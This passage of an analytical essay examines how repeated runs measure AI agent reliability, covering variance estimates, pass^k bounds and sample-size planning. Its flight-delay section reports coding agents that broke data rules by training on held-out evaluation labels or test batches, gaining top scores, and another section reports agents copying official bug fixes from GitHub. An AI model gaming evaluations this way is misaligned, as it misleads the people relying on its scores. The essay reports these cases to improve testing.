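Repeated success matters less when a person reviews every result. Suppose a task takes someone an hour, and reviewing an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the person redoes the failures, the average time per task is 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 16 minutes. This average depends on how often the agent fails, not on whether it fails the same tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this point, saying that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10% of tasks could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake, which is harder when the agent confidently reports success.

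These arguments concern how much variation matters, not whether it has fallen. A more direct objection is that reliability will follow from capability, so it needs no separate measure. Rabanser and colleagues reply that reliability follows from capability only near perfect accuracy, and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. But their leaderboard partly supports the objection, since the most accurate agents repeat about 95% of their successes.

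The claim of slow improvement therefore holds for outcome consistency on GAIA and for agents' ability to recognize their own failures, but not for repeated success, which has improved a great deal, mainly because agents have become more accurate. Still, the agent with 79.0% accuracy would fail at least one of two attempts on about a quarter of tasks, which is too often for most unattended work. Princeton could track repeated success directly by publishing pass^5 for each new model on the same tasks, using the five runs it already makes.

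## What can a small rerun probe establish?

The Princeton group ran every task five times, but many published scores come from a single run. A tester can check how repeatable such a score is with a rerun probe, which repeats a small set of tasks a few times. Running 40 tasks twice would cost $400 at the $5 a run assumed earlier, and would give an estimate of the within-task variance v.

### Estimating variance from two runs

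The tester should compare the two runs task by task, because many results can change even when the overall score doesn't. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on both runs of the same 278 tasks, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had different results. Since the scores were equal, 24 tasks must have gone from success to failure and 24 from failure to success.

Two runs of a task disagree if the first succeeds and the second fails, or the reverse. If the runs are independent, each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

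$$P(\text{disagree})=2p(1-p)$$

Averaged over tasks, p(1 − p) is v, so the expected share of tasks that disagree is 2v. If D of N tasks disagree, the estimate is half the disagreement rate:

$$\hat v=\frac{D}{2N}$$

This is the earlier formula for v with K = 2. It is right on average for any mix of easy and hard tasks, and the tester doesn't need to know p for any of them.

Suppose a tester draws 40 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500, runs each twice, and finds eight disagreements. The disagreement rate is 20%, so v is about 0.10. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 10% to 35%, which puts v between 0.05 and 0.17. On a benchmark of 500 similar tasks, the standard deviation between whole runs would be

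$$s=\sqrt{\frac{v}{500}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500}}\approx 1.4\ \text{points}$$

with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 points.

That estimate is rough, but it compares well with what a tester can learn from a handful of total scores. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores ranged from 79.6% to 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. With only five scores, the usual 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the upper end is about five times the lower end. In the invented probe, the upper end is less than twice the lower end, after 80 single-task runs instead of 2,500. Comparing the five Chronos runs task by task would narrow the interval a great deal without any new runs.

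*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a small check of the method on real data. A small coding agent tried 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. Based on the variation within tasks, the difference between the sessions should have a standard deviation of 1.44 percentage points. The agent solved 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. This is consistent with the formula, though one comparison can't confirm it.

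### Running the probe

The estimate relies on the tasks being typical of the benchmark and the conditions being the same on both runs. The tester should therefore draw the tasks at random before seeing any results. Rerunning only the failures, for example, makes a system appear to improve even if its ability hasn't changed. System B from the opening example, which succeeds 60% of the time on every task, would fail about 40 of 100 tasks on the first run and solve about 24 of those on the second.

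*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes this effect in reruns of tasks that already had recorded results. The reruns tended to be worse than recorded successes and better than recorded failures. The choice of tasks may also explain why Sonnet's outcomes varied on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of runs but on 46.0% of 50 of those tasks in another. A random draw of 50 would have included about 13 varying tasks rather than 23, so either the 50 were not typical or something changed between the two sets of runs.

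Next, the tester should fix the model version, the harness and the budget (the limits on time, steps and tokens). Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, so automatic updates need to be off. The company hosting the model can also affect scores. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, ran the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small gap but larger than chance would readily produce. Blackwell and colleagues recommend recording the service, version, settings and date of every experiment.

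Every run of a task also needs to start from the same state. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) ensures this by giving each task its own simulated email, calendar and other services. Internet access can also make an agent look more reliable than it is, because the agent can copy the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official bug fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access.

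A simple way to spread the runs over time is to run all 40 tasks once in random order, then again the next day in a different order. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, but sent all five requests for a problem in one batch, so they couldn't check for drift over time. They advise others to record the time of each request or mix the order.

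A longer gap does give the provider more time to change something. Fortunately, small changes do little harm. If the success probability moves from p₁ to p₂ between the runs, the chance of disagreement is

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)=p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)+(p_1-p_2)^2$$

The last term is the effect of the change, and a rise from 60% to 70% adds only one percentage point to the disagreement rate. A large change would probably show up in the direction of the disagreements. If four of the eight tasks improve and four get worse, there is no sign of a change. If nothing has changed, the chance that all eight move in the same direction is less than 1%.

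Calculating the standard deviation of a whole run from v also requires assuming that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, an average of 69.4%, and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The excess could be chance, but a fault that affects many tasks at once, such as a slow shared tool, would also increase the standard deviation. A probe would miss such a fault if it occurred during neither of the two passes.

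The tester should keep every outcome, including crashes and timeouts. In the scientific tasks that Wiedmann and colleagues studied, agents often finished one run and timed out on the next, so dropping unfinished runs would remove much of the disagreement between runs that a probe is meant to measure.

Some crashes are not caused by the agent, and the tester needs a rule for counting them before starting. Liu and Han count an attempt that hits a time or step limit like any other, but exclude attempts lost to infrastructure faults. Recording the cause of each failure lets the tester apply such a rule. Kimi K2.6 came last on AgentLens, a test of coding assistants, mainly because a fault at the company hosting it garbled its instructions to tools. Those failures are relevant to someone deciding whether to use Kimi through that company, but not to someone judging the model itself.

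If a language model judges the work, the tester should also save every attempt so the judge can rescore it without rerunning the agent, as in *MM-ToolSandBox*.

### What the results show

Even a small rerun probe can show that a system is not deterministic, meaning that it doesn't always get the same result on the same task. A single disagreement between runs is enough, provided that the conditions and scoring were the same.

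The disagreements also identify unstable tasks, which the tester can examine to see where the runs parted. Two runs will miss many of them, however. The chance of seeing both a success and a failure depends on p and the number of runs:

| Success probability | Two runs | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 32% | 48% | 67% |
| 95% | 10% | 14% | 23% |

If all the variation in the invented probe came from tasks with a 50% success probability, the eight disagreements would suggest about 16 such tasks among the 40.

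Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found a similar number of unstable tasks with five runs. Their benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one bad-tempered, which makes 32 tasks. They chose GLM-5.1 for the reruns because they expected a mid-range model to show variation. It passed the automatic checks on all five runs of 15 tasks, failed on all five runs of one, and had mixed results on the other 16:

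| Passes in five runs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 15 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The average pass rate is 72.5%, but only 47% of the tasks passed every time. The corrected formula gives a v of about 0.13, so two runs would disagree on about eight tasks on average, half as many as the 16 that had mixed results across five runs.

Podivilov and colleagues describe their setup as stable because its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. That index averages six scores, five of them from a language model's reviews. With a v of 0.13 and only 32 tasks, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of about six points. The index may be steady enough to rank assistants, but a change of a few points in the pass rate from one night to the next is weak evidence that an assistant has changed.

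A probe also gives a direct estimate of pass^2. Suppose that in the invented probe, the system succeeded twice on 20 tasks, failed twice on 12, and succeeded once and failed once on eight. The average score is 48 successes in 80 runs, or 60%, and pass^2 is 20 in 40, or 50%. After one success, the system would succeed again on the same task about 83% of the time. With 40 tasks, the 95% interval for pass^2 is about 35% to 65%, so the probe would distinguish a fairly dependable system from a poor one but not from a slightly better one.

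Repeated runs of some recent systems disagree much less often. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, reports five runs of Astra at low effort on 50 tasks. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six tasks. These counts imply that two runs would disagree on only 1.6% of tasks, even though the random seed for each task changed between runs. A probe of 40 such tasks would usually find one disagreement or none.

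### How large should the next study be?

The most practical use of a probe is to plan a larger experiment. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one on a fixed benchmark. If the developer runs each version n times and the total score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

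By the usual standard, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true difference d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With s = 1.5 points, the median in the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes nine runs per system (2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, rounded up). Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs (35.3 rounded up), because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. On 500 tasks at $5 per attempt, testing both systems would cost $45,000 for the 2-point gain and $180,000 for the 1-point gain.

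The number of runs needed also grows with the square of s, so borrowing s from another study is risky. In the invented probe, s is about 1.4 points, and detecting a 2-point gain takes eight runs per system. But the interval for s is 1.0 to 1.9 points, so the right number could be anywhere from five to 14. A cautious developer would plan for the upper end, or start with five runs and recalculate.

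Differences between real systems are larger still. The table converts several published sets of reruns to the same scale, as if each benchmark had 500 similar tasks:

| Reruns | Two runs disagree on | Standard deviation | Runs per system for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 on *AgentLens* | 26% | 1.6 points | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini on *ComponentBench* | 17% | 1.3 points | 7 |
| Coding models on 45 hard tasks, median (Liu and Han) | 13% | 1.1 points | 6 |
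| Small coding agent on 128 tasks (*Contain, Conform, Compare*) | 11% | 1.0 points | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks (Liu and Han) | 6–8% | 0.8–0.9 points | 3–4 |
| Astra on *cua-speedrun* | 1.6% | 0.4 points | 1 |

These figures depend on the tasks as well as the models. Both of Liu and Han's rows come from SWE-bench Verified, but the 45 tasks are the ones that take people longest.

A researcher comparing many setups can also use a probe to decide which ones need more runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) covers eight baseline setups and 24 variations on them. Running all of them three times would have cost about $7,500, so the researchers ran each baseline three times to see how much its results varied, then repeated only nine of the 24 variations.

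Even two runs can prevent a mistaken conclusion. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a gap that would have been statistically significant if that had been the only run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

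Variation between runs is especially likely to change rankings when systems have similar scores. *ReasonBENCH*, a study of ten reasoning methods and ten models, finds that this variation is often large enough to change their order. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two kinds of prompt. Three runs in each of these four settings gave 12 single-run rankings. Ten of the 12 ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs combined. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these inversions, so Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend two runs as a default.

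The 83% probably overstates the benefit of a second run, because the combined ranking includes the runs being compared with it. If each run's score has variance s² around the true score, the average squared gap between one run and the three-run average is (2/3)s². For the average of two of those runs, it is (1/6)s², which is 75% smaller. Measured against the true score, the average squared gap falls by only 50%, from s² to s²/2. A second run is still worthwhile, but a fairer test would compare the rankings with a separate set of runs.

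### More runs or more tasks?

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) seem to show that two runs per task are far too few. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each GAIA question and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between tasks, from increasing numbers of runs. The correlation fell as they added runs, and they conclude that it settles after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest.

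Most of that fall comes from their formula. They take the variance of the observed success rates as b, without the v/K correction. With two runs, the calculation therefore uses b + v/2 in place of b. If ρ₂ is the published value from two runs, the corrected value is

$$\rho=\frac{3\rho_2-1}{1+\rho_2}$$

Applying this to their results gives:

| Model and GAIA level | Two runs, published | Two runs, corrected | 64 runs, published |
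|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, level 1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, level 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, level 2 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, level 2 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, level 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, level 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In five of the six cases, the corrected value from two runs is almost the same as the value from 64 runs. The exception is GPT-4o on level 3, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time on 26 questions, so the estimate was based on few successes.

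The correction removes the bias but not the chance error in any one probe. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured that error by estimating the intraclass correlation on half of their programming problems and checking it against the other half. The estimate was off by an average of 0.10 to 0.11 with two runs per problem, and still by 0.08 with all five, because most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

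Dividing a fixed number of runs among more or fewer tasks makes little difference to the precision of the estimate of v. Suppose 40% of tasks have a 50% success probability and the rest give the same result on every run, which gives the same v of 0.10 as the invented probe. Running 40 tasks twice, 27 tasks three times or 20 tasks four times all give a standard error of about 0.03. The tester can therefore choose more tasks to cover more task families, or more runs per task to find a larger share of the unstable tasks and measure longer streaks.

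## What can a small rerun probe not establish?

A small probe can't show that a system is highly reliable. If a system succeeds on all five runs of a task, its success probability could still be as low as 0.55.

### Runs without a failure

If the runs are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which an unbroken string of successes would happen only 5% of the time:

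$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

For five runs this gives 0.55. The usual error bar is useless here because it depends on p̂(1 − p̂), which is zero when every run succeeds. The interval would run from 100% to 100%. This is an extreme case of the problem described in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, which argues that standard error bars usually make results on small benchmarks look far too certain.

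Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs needed to show a high success rate. A single failure raises the number by more than half:

| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computer networks, plans its experiments with this rule and concludes that it needs a few hundred runs per condition to claim that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95% confidence.

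A system is likely to pass such a test only if its true success rate is considerably higher than the rate being tested. A system with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time. At $5 a run, 299 runs cost about $1,500 for a single task, or almost $750,000 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Pooling tasks helps when only the average matters. If a system succeeds on both runs of all 40 tasks in a probe, its average success probability on those tasks is at least 96.3%, with 95% confidence. For new tasks from the same sampling frame, the bound is 92.8%, because a random sample of 40 could miss every task the system always fails, even if such tasks made up 7.2% of the frame. The bound for any one task is much weaker, because two successes in two runs are compatible with a success probability as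 low as 22%.

### The size of the noise

Some testers run a whole benchmark a few times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. If the scores are roughly normal, there is a standard interval for the true standard deviation σ, which textbooks such as HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008) derive from the chi-squared distribution:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

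Here s is the standard deviation of K scores, and the two χ² values come from a table for K − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column below applies the interval to an observed standard deviation of 1.5 points and gives the number of runs per system needed to detect a 2-point gain:

| Whole-benchmark runs | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of s | Runs per system for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 3 to 349 |
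| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 4 to 73 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 5 to 30 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 6 to 16 |

Three scores are therefore almost useless for planning a larger study. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, is typical of current practice. In its first round, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. To check the order, *CRM-Agent-Bench* added two more rounds and reported the standard deviation across all three. The extra rounds improve the averages, but the standard deviation could be wrong by a factor of six.

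### What more tasks can't reveal

If a tester runs each task only two or three times, adding tasks improves the estimates of v and pass^2, but no number of tasks will show how often the system would succeed eight times in a row.

The proof is short. Averaged over tasks, the chance of exactly c successes in K runs is

$$P(c)=\binom{K}{c}\,E\big[p^{c}(1-p)^{K-c}\big]$$

Multiplying out the expression in brackets leaves no power of p above p^K, so P(c) depends only on the first K moments of p, which are the averages of p, p², …, p^K. The tester can recover each moment from the results, because the average of p^j is pass^j. K runs per task therefore reveal the first K moments and nothing else about p. If two systems have the same first K moments, their results will have the same probability distribution however many tasks the tester draws.

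Consider two invented systems, D and E. D has a success probability of 0.2 on half of all tasks and 0.8 on the other half. E always fails 18% of tasks, always solves another 18%, and has a success probability of 0.5 on the remaining 64%. Their first three moments are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{D:}\quad&\tfrac{0.2+0.8}{2}=0.5,\quad \tfrac{0.04+0.64}{2}=0.34,\quad \tfrac{0.008+0.512}{2}=0.26\\ \text{E:}\quad&0.32+0.18=0.5,\quad 0.16+0.18=0.34,\quad 0.08+0.18=0.26\end{aligned}$$

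With two runs, both systems would on average succeed twice on 34% of tasks, fail twice on 34%, and have mixed results on 32%. Three runs can't separate them either. But E is far more likely to produce a long streak, because it never fails on 18% of tasks:

| Successes in a row | D | E | Beta distribution fitted to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 22.0% | 21.2% |
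| 8 | 8.4% | 18.3% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 18.0% | 5.8% |

Any system with the same first three moments as D and E has a pass^8 between theirs. The lower limit comes from the cubic curve that touches p⁸ at 0.2 and 0.8. This curve never rises above p⁸ between 0 and 1, so its average over a system's tasks is at most that system's pass^8. The average depends only on the first three moments, so it is the same for every matching system. For D it equals pass^8, so no matching system can have a lower pass^8 than D. A cubic that touches p⁸ at 0.5 and meets it at 0 and 1 gives the upper limit in the same way. With only two runs per task, the possible range for pass^8 is wider, from 3.4% to 26.5%.

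A fourth run would start to show a difference between the two systems. D would succeed in exactly two of the four runs on 15% of tasks, and E would do so on 24%, but telling these rates apart reliably would take about 150 tasks.

The general result comes from *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017), which uses the example of a survey that records whether each of a million people caught flu in each of five years. The paper proves that with K observations per person, no method for estimating the spread of individual risks can guarantee an average error below 1/(4K), however many people take part. For repeated runs, that limit is 0.125 with two runs per task and 0.05 with five.

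Two runs per task are occasionally enough to determine how success rates vary across tasks. If many coins are flipped twice each, and a quarter land heads both times and a quarter land tails both times, nearly all of them must be fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Two runs would also be enough for B, whose tasks are all equally uncertain, and for A and C, whose runs never disagree. Most real systems fall between these extremes, where two runs are not enough.

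Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how large the gap can be in practice. They used published records of Llama 3 models trying each problem 10,000 times to test how well fewer runs would have predicted the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. For the larger model on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, the true share was 3.1%. Results from 16 runs per problem would have been compatible with any share from 0.003% to 7.6%, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1–3.2%.

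The same uncertainty affects majority voting, where a system answers a yes-or-no question many times and gives the most common answer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) derives exact limits on voting accuracy from two runs per question. For a system with the same first two moments as D and E, accuracy could approach anything from 18% to 82% as the number of votes grows without limit. With enough votes, E would get all its uncertain questions right if its success probability on them were slightly above 0.5, and all of them wrong if it were slightly below.

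### Does a beta distribution fill the gap?

One reply is that real success probabilities don't follow arbitrary patterns, so a tester can assume a plausible shape and fit it to the data. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which can be U-shaped, flat or single-peaked. It has two parameters, α and β, and two runs per task are enough to estimate them. If success probabilities follow this distribution, the number of successes in K runs is beta-binomial:

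$$P(c)=\binom{K}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;K-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. For both D and E, the fit gives α = β = 0.89 and a pass^8 of 12.4%, which is too high for D and too low for E. The data can't correct the forecast, because they are the same for both systems. The assumed shape supplies the answer.

The beta-binomial is still a clear improvement on a plain binomial model, in which every run has the same success probability. Real results are usually more spread out than the binomial predicts, which is called overdispersion. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found this when several language models judged the same items. The number of correct judgments per item clustered near both extremes, with most models right or most wrong, while the binomial model predicted a single peak in the middle.

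Overdispersion remains even after allowing for some tasks being harder than others. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, uses a model that gives each vulnerability its own difficulty and each system its own strength. A beta-binomial version of this model still predicted results much better than a binomial one. The extra spread could arise because particular systems are unusually good or bad at particular vulnerabilities, or because repeated runs aren't fully independent. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found similar overdispersion on a mathematics contest and a test of tool use. Allowing for it hardly changed the ranking of agents but showed that standard methods substantially understate uncertainty.

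Better error bars can still be too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated how often AI judges accept wrong answers, using repeated judgments of each answer. The binomial intervals missed the rate computed from human labels in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial intervals contained that rate in 19 of 21 settings on the easier set of answers, but only 12 of 21 on the harder set.

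*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for forecasting with the beta-binomial. They predicted the share of problems a model would solve within as many as 1,000 attempts, using far fewer runs per problem, then checked the predictions against 10,000 runs of each problem. The beta-binomial was much more accurate than earlier methods, which mostly extended a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They also suggest using more of the runs on the hardest problems, since those determine how many remain unsolved. Their method assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures.

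Singh and Singh found that the forecast failed badly on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. A beta-binomial fitted to 64 runs per problem predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The figure in the full records was about 0.21%, some 200 times higher. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved on only 13 of 10,000 runs. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to those problems gives almost no weight to one very hard exception. On the other three sets of results, the forecasts were too pessimistic, by 6% to 43%.

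A beta-binomial model is therefore reasonable for error bars and short forecasts. After three runs, the forecast of pass^4 for D or E can't be off by more than one percentage point. For forecasts of eight or 20 successes in a row, the tester should either publish the full range of possible values or do more runs.

### Fifty-two runs of the same job

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how far a few runs can mislead. The researchers had coding agents improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments. The final program then made predictions for a million flights the agent had never seen. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting program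 scored 0.7148.

They first ran each of six harnesses on each of six models three times. For four of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between a single harness's best and worst runs. If all the harnesses had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a ratio of about 0.9.

They then chose three harnesses and two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The averages below leave out runs that broke the task's rules:

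| Harness and model | Average AUC | Standard deviation between runs | Rule-breaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 1 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 3 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 1 |

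The best and worst averages differ by 0.0095, less than the median standard deviation of 0.0107. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Detecting the largest gap between harnesses on a given model would take about 39 to 113 runs per harness, depending on the model. These numbers are optimistic because they come from the widest gaps in the data.

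A team might reasonably ignore differences this small. Three runs could easily detect the cost difference the study found on one model, where the same job averaged $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code at list prices. Claude Code cost more mainly because it could rarely reuse stored calculations from earlier requests.

Rule-breaking is harder to catch with a small probe. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained the program on labeled data meant only for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The seven highest scores in the study came from these ten runs. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the differences between the averages. At a rate of ten in 312, a probe of three runs would include a rule-breaking run only about 9% of the time. But when it did, a tester who picked the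 highest-scoring run without checking the code would probably pick that one.

A few attempts are much more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. Taking the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, and taking the best of ten raised it to 0.7548. The main benefit was protection against bad luck, since going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th-percentile score by 0.0240 but the 95th-percentile score by only 0.0076. Picking the best attempt worked because each agent could test its program on 100,000 labeled flights, and the scores from those tests put the runs in almost the same order as the hidden scores.

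Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091. With 52 runs per pairing, this gain was clearly real, at 7.1 standard errors. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

The hidden flights came from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used to check their work. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and 33 of the 446 runs that followed the rules did worse than the starting code. The benefit of taking the best of three fell by about three quarters. Fifty-two repetitions gave precise averages for 2006, but more repetitions would not have revealed this drop without data from another year.

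The study measures a continuous score on one task, so its run counts may not apply elsewhere. For example, a benchmark average over hundreds of tasks cancels out much of the random variation.

### Results with the wrong sign

When the noise is large, a single comparison can easily point in the wrong direction. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use model to correct specific mistakes, such as failing to click a filter for remote jobs. They repeated the same training five times, and the resulting models clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. In an earlier draft, they had reported no successes in 14 tries and concluded that this kind of training couldn't fix the mistake.

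They then considered a published gain of 7.7 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. If results there varied as much as their own, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, a comparison of single runs would show a loss instead of a gain 33% to 44% of the time. Even with a 20-point gain, this would happen 25% to 34% of the time.

These percentages depend almost entirely on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, a 7.7-point gain would have the wrong sign in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons, and a 2-point gain in about 17%. Sahu and Pandey don't show that the published gain is wrong, and they acknowledge that they couldn't rerun that experiment.

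A rerun probe also can't detect their variation, because it arises between one training run and the next. Testing the same trained model again gave identical results, so a probe would have found no noise, even though repeating the training could turn a success rate of 86% into 0%.

On the remote-jobs task, ten trainings fell into two groups. About 40% of the models clicked the filter roughly 9% of the time, and the other 60% clicked it roughly 80% of the time. The average, about 52%, is far from both groups' rates. A statistical test for two peaks showed little sign of them after five trainings and only suggestive evidence after ten. Intervals that assume a normal distribution are unreliable in such cases.

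### Other families, versions and wordings

A probe's results apply only to the sampling frame its tasks came from. If a tester draws task families at random and the system passes in every one, the earlier formula for runs without a failure gives a lower bound on breadth, with n as the number of families. With ten families, the system passes in at least 74% of all families, and with 59 the bound rises to 95%. With a single family the bound is only 5%, no matter how many tasks the tester tries in it or how often. A probe of system A in just one of its six good families would find perfect reliability but would not reveal that A always fails in four others.

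Comparisons between systems may not hold on other tasks either. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that model rankings vary substantially between subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

A new version of the model or harness can change every success probability, so it needs a new probe. In the flight experiment, pi had the lowest average of the three harnesses on GLM-5.3 Flash but the highest on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Moving to the larger GLM-5.3 raised pi's average by 0.0152 but OpenCode's by only 0.0055. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed this pattern after seeing the data, and it was less clear on the 2007 flights, but they still recommend testing again whenever the model, harness or hosting service changes.

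Reruns with fixed instructions also can't show what would happen if a user phrased the request differently. If a system always completes a task with six wordings of the request and always fails with four others, rerunning any one wording would give perfectly consistent results, but a user who picked one of the ten at random would succeed only 60% of the time. *ReliableEval* (2025) deals with this by testing models on many rewordings of each question. In a probe, a tester could draw a new wording at random for each run. Liu points out that the two-run calculations would still be valid, because every run has the same overall chance of success. Disagreements between runs would then reflect both changes in wording and ordinary variation.

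### How harmful are the failures?

A success rate treats all failures alike, whether an agent leaves a report unfinished or deletes a customer's records. *ANI-Gamut* therefore measures the size of any damage separately from how often it happens.

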